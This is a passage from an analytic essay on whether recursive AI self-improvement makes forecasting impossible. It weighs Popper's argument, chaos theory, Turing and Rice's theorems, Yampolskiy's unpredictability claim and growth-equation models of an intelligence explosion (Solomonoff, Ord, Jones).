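All these estimates treat past volatility as a guide to future volatility, and recursive self-improvement could make it a poor one. Suppose that some measure of AI capability has doubled every year for a decade, with a volatility of 0.2. AI systems then take over the research, and the measure starts doubling every six months. After five years it will have grown 1,024-fold instead of the predicted 32-fold. The forecast is off by a factor of 32, whereas the table gives a typical error of a factor of 1.7. The forecaster would have been confident in it because the data from when humans did the research didn't show how much the trend could change.

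Using a different method might not help. Many forecasters predict costs from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Groups of forecasters can also make the same error. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that nearly all groups had underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. This might mean that the pace itself had changed, but a single surprise shared by all the groups could produce the same pattern of errors.

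Several of the trends in Farmer and Lafond's data broke, and the errors they measured include those breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. That is good evidence about the kinds of break that have already happened but, like Kurzweil's charts, it comes entirely from research led by people. Hanson partly answered this objection in 1998. He pointed out that computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems got harder at the same time, so a change in how people do research need not change the trend.

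Whether forecasts recover after a change in trend depends on whether the new trend is stable. If capability changes once from doubling every year to doubling every six months, a forecaster who uses the latest ten years of data will have the new trend right within ten years, and much sooner with monthly data. Foresight would be poor for a while and then recover. But if each generation of AI changes the speed at which the next arrives, the trend keeps changing and the estimate never catches up. Farmer and Lafond note that when the trend itself varies, squared errors can grow faster than the square of the time ahead. Forecasts would then worsen faster than in the table, but still without a point at which foresight suddenly ends.

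Hanson responds by looking at past changes of process. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he describes the acceleration of human capacity as "lumpy", concentrated in a few big transitions, from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry. If such transitions follow a pattern, a forecaster can extend it even though each transition breaks the trend before it. But three transitions give very little idea of how much they vary.

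By 2023 Hanson was using this pattern to forecast well past the arrival of advanced AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which disputes his optimism about safety, quotes him as saying that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years and that AI is the most likely cause of a change to a faster mode of growth. He expected the transition to take roughly a decade, which he considered plenty of time for ordinary testing to show whether AI systems behaved as intended. He also thought another transition, to a still faster mode, might follow within a year or two.

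This is still a forecast about what lies beyond Vinge's wall, and it includes durations. But the industrial era has lasted more than two centuries, and on Hanson's view the next era might last a year or two. Someone living in that era who could foresee events only until the next transition would see at most a year or two ahead.

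## Whether chaos, undecidability or the growth of knowledge makes prediction impossible

Hanson, More and Nielsen argued largely from experience, which would count for little against a proof that prediction is impossible. Philosophers, meteorologists and computer scientists have all found limits on prediction that hold however clever the forecaster is, and several writers have applied them to AI. To support the event-horizon definition, such a limit has to stop forecasters from beating even a simple baseline, since nobody claims to forecast perfectly. It also has to start, or become much tighter, when machines take over the research, because a limit that applied equally to the steam engine can't mark a singularity.

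### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had shown in 1957 that nobody can predict the course of history. He was attacking what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws from which we can work out its next stage, as many Marxists believed. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out his argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
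2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. Historicists are looking for such a theory, so their project fails.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper supported by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known how the internet would work, that knowledge would have been part of what was known in 1957. Popper admitted that this falls short of a proof, but said he had a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. A computer that could print tomorrow's results today would already have them. A faster machine might predict a slower one's results, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's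 *Karl Popper*, he held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, and the faster machine would be part of that society.

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, explained his version to the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. In 1900, physicists had just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could produce energy, so no forecast of energy production could have included nuclear power. Even a forecaster who had somehow known about nuclear power would have gone wrong. He might have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels by mid-century and prevent global warming, because he could not have foreseen the environmental movement that opposed it. Deutsch goes further than Popper. According to a LessWrong post, *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, he thinks that even assigning probabilities to events that new ideas will affect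 is invalid.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition, because Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now. A professor could likewise tell his students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape history, as they have before, but this conclusion comes from experience, and Popper claimed to have reached it by logic.

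Someone can also predict that a discovery will happen without making it. People in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The physicists who planned the Large Hadron Collider could predict that it would show whether the Higgs boson existed, but they didn't know what the result would be.

Popper said that his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, illustrates the difference with two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina in 2023. Milei predicted that technology would bring an economic singularity, but gave no date. He also predicted that if Argentina lifted its currency controls without a strong rise in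 confidence, inflation would reach 150% in the better case and about 450% in the worse one. Masrani counts the singularity forecast as the kind of prophecy Popper objected to. The inflation forecast is legitimate because one can check whether the conditions held and whether it came true.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a bigger problem for AI forecasters. A law holds everywhere, while a trend describes one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. In Popper's terms, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system, unlike modern society, is isolated and repetitive.

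But all of this was equally true before anyone built a computer. Deutsch's example comes from 1900. If the growth of knowledge makes the future unforeseeable, it has done so for as long as people have been discovering things, so the arrival of superintelligence would not be the point at which prediction first became impossible.

The argument also does not rule out forecasting rates of progress. Engineers in 1980 did not know how to make the transistors of 2000, but a forecaster who extended the trend in cost would have done well. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts all depended on inventions that nobody had yet made, and the errors still grew in a fairly regular way. This is difficult to reconcile with Deutsch's view that probabilities make no sense here. He could correctly reply that nobody has explained those trends and that they could end at any time, but a forecaster can include that risk in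 the probabilities. New knowledge would also not remove any of Nielsen's limits that are real.

AI may still tighten Popper's limit. If research speeds up tenfold, a ten-year forecast will have to allow for about as many unknown discoveries as a hundred-year forecast does now. That supports Vinge's weak claim that progress will become less understandable.

In September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. A week later it announced that the model had solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Popper's argument explains why nobody at OpenAI could have written down the proof beforehand, but not why they misjudged the chance of getting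 one. Estimating that chance was ordinary forecasting, and a better forecaster might have put it higher.

### How fast small errors grow

Popper had another argument, about measurement, which the biologist John Maynard Smith described in a London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew all the laws of physics and the present state of the universe, and so could calculate the whole future. Popper replied that nobody can measure the present exactly, and that a tiny difference now can make an enormous difference later. Mathematicians now study such behaviour as chaos.

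How far ahead one can see in a chaotic system follows from a short calculation. Suppose a measurement is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and that the error grows exponentially at a rate $\lambda$. After a time $t$ it is

$$\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}.$$

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\varepsilon e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

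$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. An error of 0.1 degrees in today's temperature becomes 3.2 degrees in ten days. A thousand is roughly ten doublings, so measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by $\ln(1000)/0.35$, or about twenty days. Extending it by another twenty days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

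So foresight in a chaotic system gets very expensive, but the formula sets no final limit. A forecaster who wants to see a year ahead can in principle do so by measuring accurately enough. (The formula applies only while errors are small. A weather forecast can't be much more wrong than a day picked at random from the same season, and once it gets that bad the forecaster has reached a prediction horizon.)

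Even if we proved that AI development is chaotic, we would learn little about how far ahead it can be predicted unless we also knew how fast small errors grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory of such systems implies that predictability will eventually decay but "says nothing about the rate of decay". The solar system is chaotic, but small errors in the planets' positions take millions of years to grow substantially, so astronomers can still predict eclipses.

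### A horizon that better data can't move

Six years before making that remark, Lorenz had described a worse obstacle to prediction than ordinary chaos. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that in some fluids two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time. Surprisingly, as Palmer (2024) notes in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

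Weather forecast errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within the storm double sooner, and errors in the small eddies within the clouds sooner still. These smaller-scale errors spread to larger scales and eventually spoil the forecast of the storm.

Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and can't represent anything smaller. Suppose it predicts storm systems well for seven days. A bigger computer allows boxes half as wide, which removes the errors at the old smallest scale but leaves those at the new one. If these grow twice as fast, they take half as long to do the same damage, so the improvement buys three and a half days. The next halving buys half as much again:

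$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

The table compares this with a system in which errors of all sizes grow equally fast, so that each halving buys another seven days.

| Times the boxes halve in width | Horizon if all errors grow equally fast (days) | Horizon if smaller errors grow faster (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 14 | 10.5 |
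| 2 | 21 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 28 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 77 | 13.99 |

The limit on weather forecasting is the closest thing in science to the horizon that Vinge's strong claim requires. Even a superintelligence with instruments in every cubic metre of air could not forecast the weather much more than two weeks ahead.

Scientists have good evidence for the real butterfly effect, though not a proof. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin found support in simulations of the atmosphere and in real forecasts, but called it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have this property. In 2024 Palmer linked the question to the Millennium Prize Problem about those equations, which OpenAI's model solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the proof shows the equations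 can "blow up", or produce a mathematical singularity. That doesn't settle how errors spread in ordinary weather, where nothing blows up. Some meteorologists also dispute the popular version of the idea. In *butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer in Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules would wipe out such a small disturbance.

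The two-week limit also applies only to the weather on particular days. Forecasters at ECMWF, the European weather centre, have made predictions up to about 27 days ahead for a belt of rain that travels around the tropics, and several months ahead for the average monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño. Averages are more predictable because many of the small errors cancel out.

Nobody has shown that small differences grow in AI research as they do in Lorenz's fluids. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, so they can run a model from two nearly identical starting points and measure how quickly the results diverge. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig cut the initial difference by a factor of a thousand. The small errors grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as Lorenz would have expected, but a weather model based on AI did not reproduce this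 growth. AI research has no accepted equations to run, and nobody can repeat the industry's last five years with one small change. Some growth equations magnify small errors, but that matters only if AI development follows them.

Small events in AI research might have large effects. An engineer might happen to try an idea that works, and the company might then build its next model around it. But other companies are often close to the same idea, so a forecast will be less wrong if one of them misses it. For example, two mathematicians had been working with AI for nearly a year on problems closely related to the one OpenAI's model solved. AI research might therefore be fairly steady on average even if its details are chaotic.

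If errors do grow with each generation of AI, recursive self-improvement could bring the horizon closer by making generations shorter. A forecaster who can see ten generations ahead can see ten years ahead when a generation takes a year, but only ten months ahead when it takes a month. This argument doesn't show that foresight ends at some point, and human history is probably chaotic too.

### What no program can decide

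Computer scientists have proved something that looks even more like a barrier to predicting AI. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing showed that no method can always tell which will happen. His argument, in modern terms, goes like this:

1. Suppose there were a program H that could examine any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program would finish.
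2. We could then write a program D that takes the code of another program and uses H to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own code as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now give D its own code. If H answers that D will finish, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

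In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. Suppose we had a perfect test for whether a program ever deletes a file. We could take any program that deletes nothing and add an instruction at the end to delete a file. The new program would delete a file if and only if the old one finishes, so the test would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

Yampolskiy uses both results to argue that AI is unpredictable. He also quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who conclude that there are fundamental limits on verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always behave well unless we run it. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which show only that no single method works for all programs. A particular program can still be predictable, such as one that prints "hello" and then stops. Running the code also doesn't help much,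 because it shows only what the program did that time.

Every method for predicting whether programs stop fails on some program, but a different method may handle that program easily. The program D is built to make H fail, and other methods may still predict it correctly. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. For centuries nobody could have said whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of the theorem in 1994, so we now know that the program will never stop.

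For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a program that runs forever although the axioms can't prove that it does. Nobody has shown that the programs that matter in AI are of this sort. Developers can also avoid the problem by writing software in a way that makes proofs possible. The makers of the CompCert compiler, for example, proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Proving that a language model behaves well is much harder because it is difficult even to state precisely what "behaving well" means, a difficulty that doesn't come from Turing's theorem.

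A forecaster may also need to answer only a limited question, such as whether a program will finish within an hour. Running the program for an hour will always answer it, but a forecaster wants the answer sooner. Some processes seem to have no shortcuts, so the only way to find out what happens after a million steps is to carry out a million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

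Wolfram's favourite examples are rows of black and white cells that change colour according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some produce patterns so complicated that he thinks nobody can predict them without going through every step. But Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, grouped the cells in such systems into blocks and looked for a rule that described only the blocks. They found that irreducible processes can be predictable at this coarser level, and sometimes have shortcuts there, although the small details are lost.

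A language model may well be irreducible in this sense, since the usual way to find out exactly what it will write is to run it. Developers learn a lot about a model's typical behaviour by running it many times before release. They can't do this with a successor that nobody has built yet, but nobody in 1930 could test the cars of 1950 either. Irreducibility doesn't prevent all useful forecasts, since people have made some about economies run by human brains, and there is surely no easier shortcut for predicting exactly what a brain will do.

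### Whether a superintelligence's decisions are a special case

Unlike these theorems, Yampolskiy's own proof is specifically about superintelligence. He argues by contradiction that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence would have to be just as intelligent. But the proof leaves out predictions that people make with help. A developer with an exact copy of a superintelligence could run the copy first, with the same inputs and random numbers, and predict what the original will decide without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that the developer and the copy together are as intelligent as the original, but then there is no contradiction, because nobody has claimed that an unaided person made the prediction. The proof works only for unaided people, and for them it is close to a truism. Most people can't predict what a pocket calculator will display when it multiplies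 two twenty-digit numbers, and anyone who could would be as good at multiplication as the calculator.

Like Vinge's argument, the proof doesn't depend on self-improvement, so we can't infer from it whether the process speeds up, slows down or stops.

Yampolskiy also suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs. As a rough rule, he expects it to be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. If he is right, each generation of AI would surprise us somewhat more than the last, and our ability to predict its actions would decline gradually, much as in Hanson's fog, rather than end at a sharp horizon.

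He concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility", though he adds that we can still make AI safer because we can predict some things about it. His conclusion may well be true of powerful systems in the real world, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, which leaves open whether somebody could prove a given system safe by a given definition.

### Self-improvement that people can predict

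The claim that recursive self-improvement is necessarily unpredictable needs only one counterexample to be false, and programmers have had one for decades.

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own code. Suppose programmers write a new optimising compiler and translate it with an old one that doesn't optimise. The new compiler works correctly but runs slowly. They then use it to translate its own code, which produces a fast version. They might hope that translating the code again with the fast version will produce an even faster one.

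When an optimising compiler compiles its own source code, the new version can run faster, but using that version to compile the same source again brings no further gain. Both versions apply the same rules for optimising code, so they produce the same output from the same input, and the third version is identical to the second. The standard build process for the GCC compiler checks that the second and third versions match, because a difference suggests a bug. We can therefore predict that the compiler will improve itself only once, without knowing any of the instructions it will produce.

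This is arguably hardly recursive, since the gain doesn't help to produce another. Programs that learn board games by playing against themselves are a better example, because each gain helps to produce the next. A program of the AlphaZero type looks ahead from each position to find better moves than its first guess. It then trains on those moves, which improves its first guesses and gives its later searches a better starting point.

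In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained many such programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Their strength rose with computing power in a regular way. Between beginner level and nearly perfect play, a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Jones could also use results from small boards to predict how much computing power the programs would need on larger ones, without having to know which moves they would discover.

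These cases show that self-improvement is not "necessarily" unpredictable, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. The compiler's loop was bound to stop because nothing new enters it. The Hex programs discovered new things, but only within a game whose rules never change, where winning is easy to measure and perfect play limits how far a program can improve. People designed the training method, and the programs could not change it. An AI system that does research may change the method, the data and even the chips, and improvement at research is much harder to measure than improvement at Hex.

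The training of large language models lies somewhere in between. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next word of a text, using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The prediction worked even though human language is open-ended, unlike a game with a fixed board. But it covered one training run with a method that people had chosen, and knowing how well a model guesses the next word isn't enough to work out which jobs it will be able to do. If AI systems keep changing the method, developers will have to use small training runs to measure a new scaling law each time, which they can do as long as each method stays in use long enough for them to finish.

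## What growth equations say about an intelligence explosion, and how small errors spread

To forecast how fast AI could improve itself, one needs a rule that connects how capable AI is now with how quickly it gets better. Most forecasters start from the same simple equation. Let $A$ be capability on some scale, and let

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p.$$

The left side is how fast capability rises. The constant $k$ sets the pace, and the growth exponent $p$ describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If $p$ is 0, better AI doesn't speed up the research, and capability rises by the same amount every year. If $p$ is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. If $p$ is above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

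To see where this leads, divide both sides by $A^p$ and integrate from a starting value $A_0$:

$$\frac{1}{A^{p-1}} = \frac{1}{A_0^{p-1}} - (p-1)kt$$

When $p$ is above 1, the right side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(p-1)\,k\,A_0^{p-1}}.$$

At that moment $1/A^{p-1}$ is zero, so $A$ is infinite. Every exponent above 1 gives such a date, however small the excess.

### A date for infinity

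The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff was the first to apply this kind of growth to AI that improves itself. Ord retells his example in a simplified form. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on those computers do all the research that makes computers faster. Once the computers are twice as fast, the researchers are too, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

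$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

This is the growth equation with $p = 2$ and $k = 1/4$. The twentieth doubling, which makes the computers a million times faster than at the start, comes two minutes before the end of the fourth year.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) set out the original model, which also includes money. At the time, the cost of computing halved every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this halving time would shrink as artificial computer scientists joined the human ones, and that a fixed yearly budget would buy more artificial scientists as prices fell. If the first year's budget bought as many artificial scientists as there were human ones, capability in the model became infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth of it, 21.5 years.

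Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had required a radically new technology each time. But he still considered at least a hundredfold growth very likely within the 11 years.

So a model of this kind gives an exact date for its breakdown and is useless afterwards. In Ord's version, capability after $t$ years is $4/(4-t)$, which becomes infinite at year four and is −4 at year five. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumes that people keep contributing at a steady pace while both the number of computers and the power of each grow with knowledge. Knowledge then follows the tangent function, which rises to infinity, reappears at minus infinity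 and climbs again, repeating the cycle without end. The equation no longer describes anything once knowledge turns negative, and a real trajectory would leave the curve earlier.

A growth equation can stop holding decades before the infinity it predicts. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues in which the world's population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that day was about 8.3 billion. The model fit past growth well, since the economist Michael Kremer later found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to $p = 2$. But the growth rate began to fall within about a decade of the forecast's publication, more than half a century before the predicted infinity.

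### Small errors in the exponent

The date depends heavily on the exponent $p$, which nobody knows precisely. The table shows capability for three close values of $p$, with $k = 1$ per year and a starting value of 1.

| Years | $p = 0.95$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.72 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 22,000 | 1.05 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 485 million | infinite |

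After one year, neighbouring columns differ by less than 3%, and no existing measure of AI capability is accurate enough to distinguish them. After ten years, the highest figure is over 300 times the lowest. After twenty years, one model has reached infinity, and the other two differ by a factor of more than 400.

Errors in the starting value and $k$ affect the forecast less than errors in $p$. Suppose the true value of $p$ is 1. A starting value that is 1% too high makes the forecast for year twenty 1% too high, and a $k$ that is 1% too high makes it 22% too high. Using 1.01 for $p$ makes the forecast too high by a factor of ten.

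Forecasts of a chaotic system go wrong mainly because of errors in the starting point, but here the main problem is not knowing the equation. Errors in the starting point matter more when $p$ is above 1, though even then they become large only late. With $p = 1.05$, a 1% error at the start grows to only about 2% after ten years, but to about 20% after nineteen.

The date at which capability passes a given level is less uncertain than the level at a given date. In the table's three models, capability reaches a million after about 20, 14 and 10 years. That range is wide, but a planner could use it. The forecasts for year twenty run from a million to infinity, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

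Even without feedback, uncertainty about growth rates compounds quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computing hardware adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms. They round the result down to 10, which gives a factor of ten billion over ten years. A yearly factor of 8 would instead give about one billion, and a factor of 12 about 62 billion. They warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the median forecast may then be of little use for decisions.

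In growth equations for an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research while the remaining problems get harder. The outcome depends on the difference between these two rates, which is hard to measure early on, when both effects are small, and either rate may change later. Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend using many models at once and revising them often. They would also like researchers to look for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from early data where self-improvement levels off, though nobody has found one.

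### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the standard equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at some date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. He replaces $kA^p$ with any function $f(A)$, so that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A).$$

The time needed for a small gain in capability is the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

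$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

If the total is finite, the model has a mathematical singularity. If it is infinite, capability grows forever but is finite at every date.

When $p = 2$, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to a finite total and capability becomes infinite in finite time. If instead $f(A) = A \log A$, successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They still approach zero, so growth is faster than any exponential, but their sum has no limit, so capability never becomes infinite. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 170 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

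Such growth could arise if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one contributed slightly more as the group grew, because they learn from each other's work. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil, who doubted infinite growth, had preferred this equation for the same reason. If research really were continuous, the equation would still be a curiosity, because slightly stronger or weaker feedback would put growth in a different class.

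### The time once round the loop

But research isn't continuous, because someone has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord's main result concerns the length of this loop, called the generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, capability can't become infinite by any date, because only finitely many loops fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount. With $p = 2$, the continuous model gives Solomonoff's infinity, but loops of a fixed length give growth that is extremely fast and still finite. Capability also stays finite if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some positive minimum.

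Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink quickly enough that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the loops add up to more than any finite amount, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

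Large gains can't make up for failing the first condition. If each loop takes half as long as the last, adding a single point of capability per loop is enough for a singularity. If loop times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, no gain per loop is large enough to produce one.

One of Ord's comparisons shows how little the classification may tell us about speed. In one system, the $n$th loop takes $1/n$ years and multiplies capability by $2^A$, where $A$ is the current capability. In another, the $n$th loop takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time. But if both start at 1, then after four loops, or just over two years, the first has a capability more than 600 digits long, while the second has barely passed 3. The second becomes infinite about 98 years later, but the first would matter much more to anyone living through those two years.

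Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would probably run out. Better training methods take months to yield gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

If there is a minimum generation time and each loop improves capability by a fixed percentage, Ord expects four phases. Growth begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. It then accelerates as AI takes over and the loops get shorter. Once the loops can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it flattens as capability approaches some ceiling. A model with $p$ above 1 might fit the second phase well and still give badly wrong predictions for the third.

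He doesn't find this especially reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What the capability number measures

All these equations treat capability as a number, but the choice of scale is partly arbitrary. Chess skill, for example, can be measured by Elo rating or by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither is the true scale. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves at a constant rate by the first measure, but its odds rise by about 78% a year, which is exponential growth, because Elo ratings are essentially the logarithm of the odds.

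So whether AI progress is "faster than exponential" can depend on the scale used to measure it. The scale matters less for whether progress reaches infinity. If a quantity grows without limit by some date, its logarithm does too, so the singularity falls on the same date on both scales.

Two scales give conflicting results when one can go to infinity and the other can't. Suppose we measure an AI system by the average number of tasks it completes between mistakes. A system that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake per hundred tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time makes one per thousand. At 100% accuracy, the number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but nothing dramatic has happened, and other systems could still be far better at harder tasks. Ord compares this to the infinity that Schwarzschild's coordinates produced at a black hole's horizon.

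The same caution applies to the task time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. An infinite task time horizon would mean that models could do the kind of work tested at any length, but they might still learn slowly or lack originality.

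A singularity depends on how $f(A)$ behaves at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Ord therefore concludes that without strong assumptions "you can neither rule out nor confirm that an explosion is under way". For example, suppose AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, capability grows as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in a year but never reaches infinity, even though a rising growth rate leads to a singularity in the standard equation.

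Despite this result, measurements can help answer what people mostly want to know, which is whether growth will keep accelerating for the next few factors of ten. Ord accepts that feedback measured above the threshold is some evidence for an explosion, and he recommends that companies report their generation times. But the measurements would have to be precise, because a small change in feedback near the threshold completely changes the long-run behaviour.

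### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists have tried to estimate the feedback from the history of research. Most use an equation that Charles Jones, whose argument about weak links appeared earlier, proposed in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In the AI version, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The number $\lambda$, at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then once software is four times as efficient, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage improvement per year.

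Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the stock of computing power $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so $L = CA$. If $C$ is fixed,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta},$$

which is the standard growth equation with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$.

Researchers usually estimate a related number, the returns $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort grows steadily, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Both $p$ and $r$ pass 1 when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, when extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty. But they are different quantities, related by

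$$p - 1 = \beta(r - 1).$$

So even a perfect estimate of $r$ wouldn't determine the date. With $r = 1.2$, a starting value of 1 and a pace of 1 per year, the model reaches infinity after 20 years if $\beta$ is 0.25 and after 10 years if $\beta$ is 0.5.

To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast the computing power needed for a given result has fallen with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled four times while research effort doubled three times, $r$ would be about 1.3. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, cites a range of 0.8 to 3.5 that Epoch AI found across several areas of AI. It also cites a later estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden, who allowed for kinds of progress other than efficiency, made other adjustments, and arrived at a central figure of 1.2, with a range from 0.4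 to 3.6. The report concludes that once AI does all the research, software improvements alone have about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

That range is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it covers very different outcomes. If $\beta$ is 0.25 and the other numbers are unchanged, the low end never reaches infinity, the central estimate reaches it in 20 years, and the high end reaches it in 18 months.

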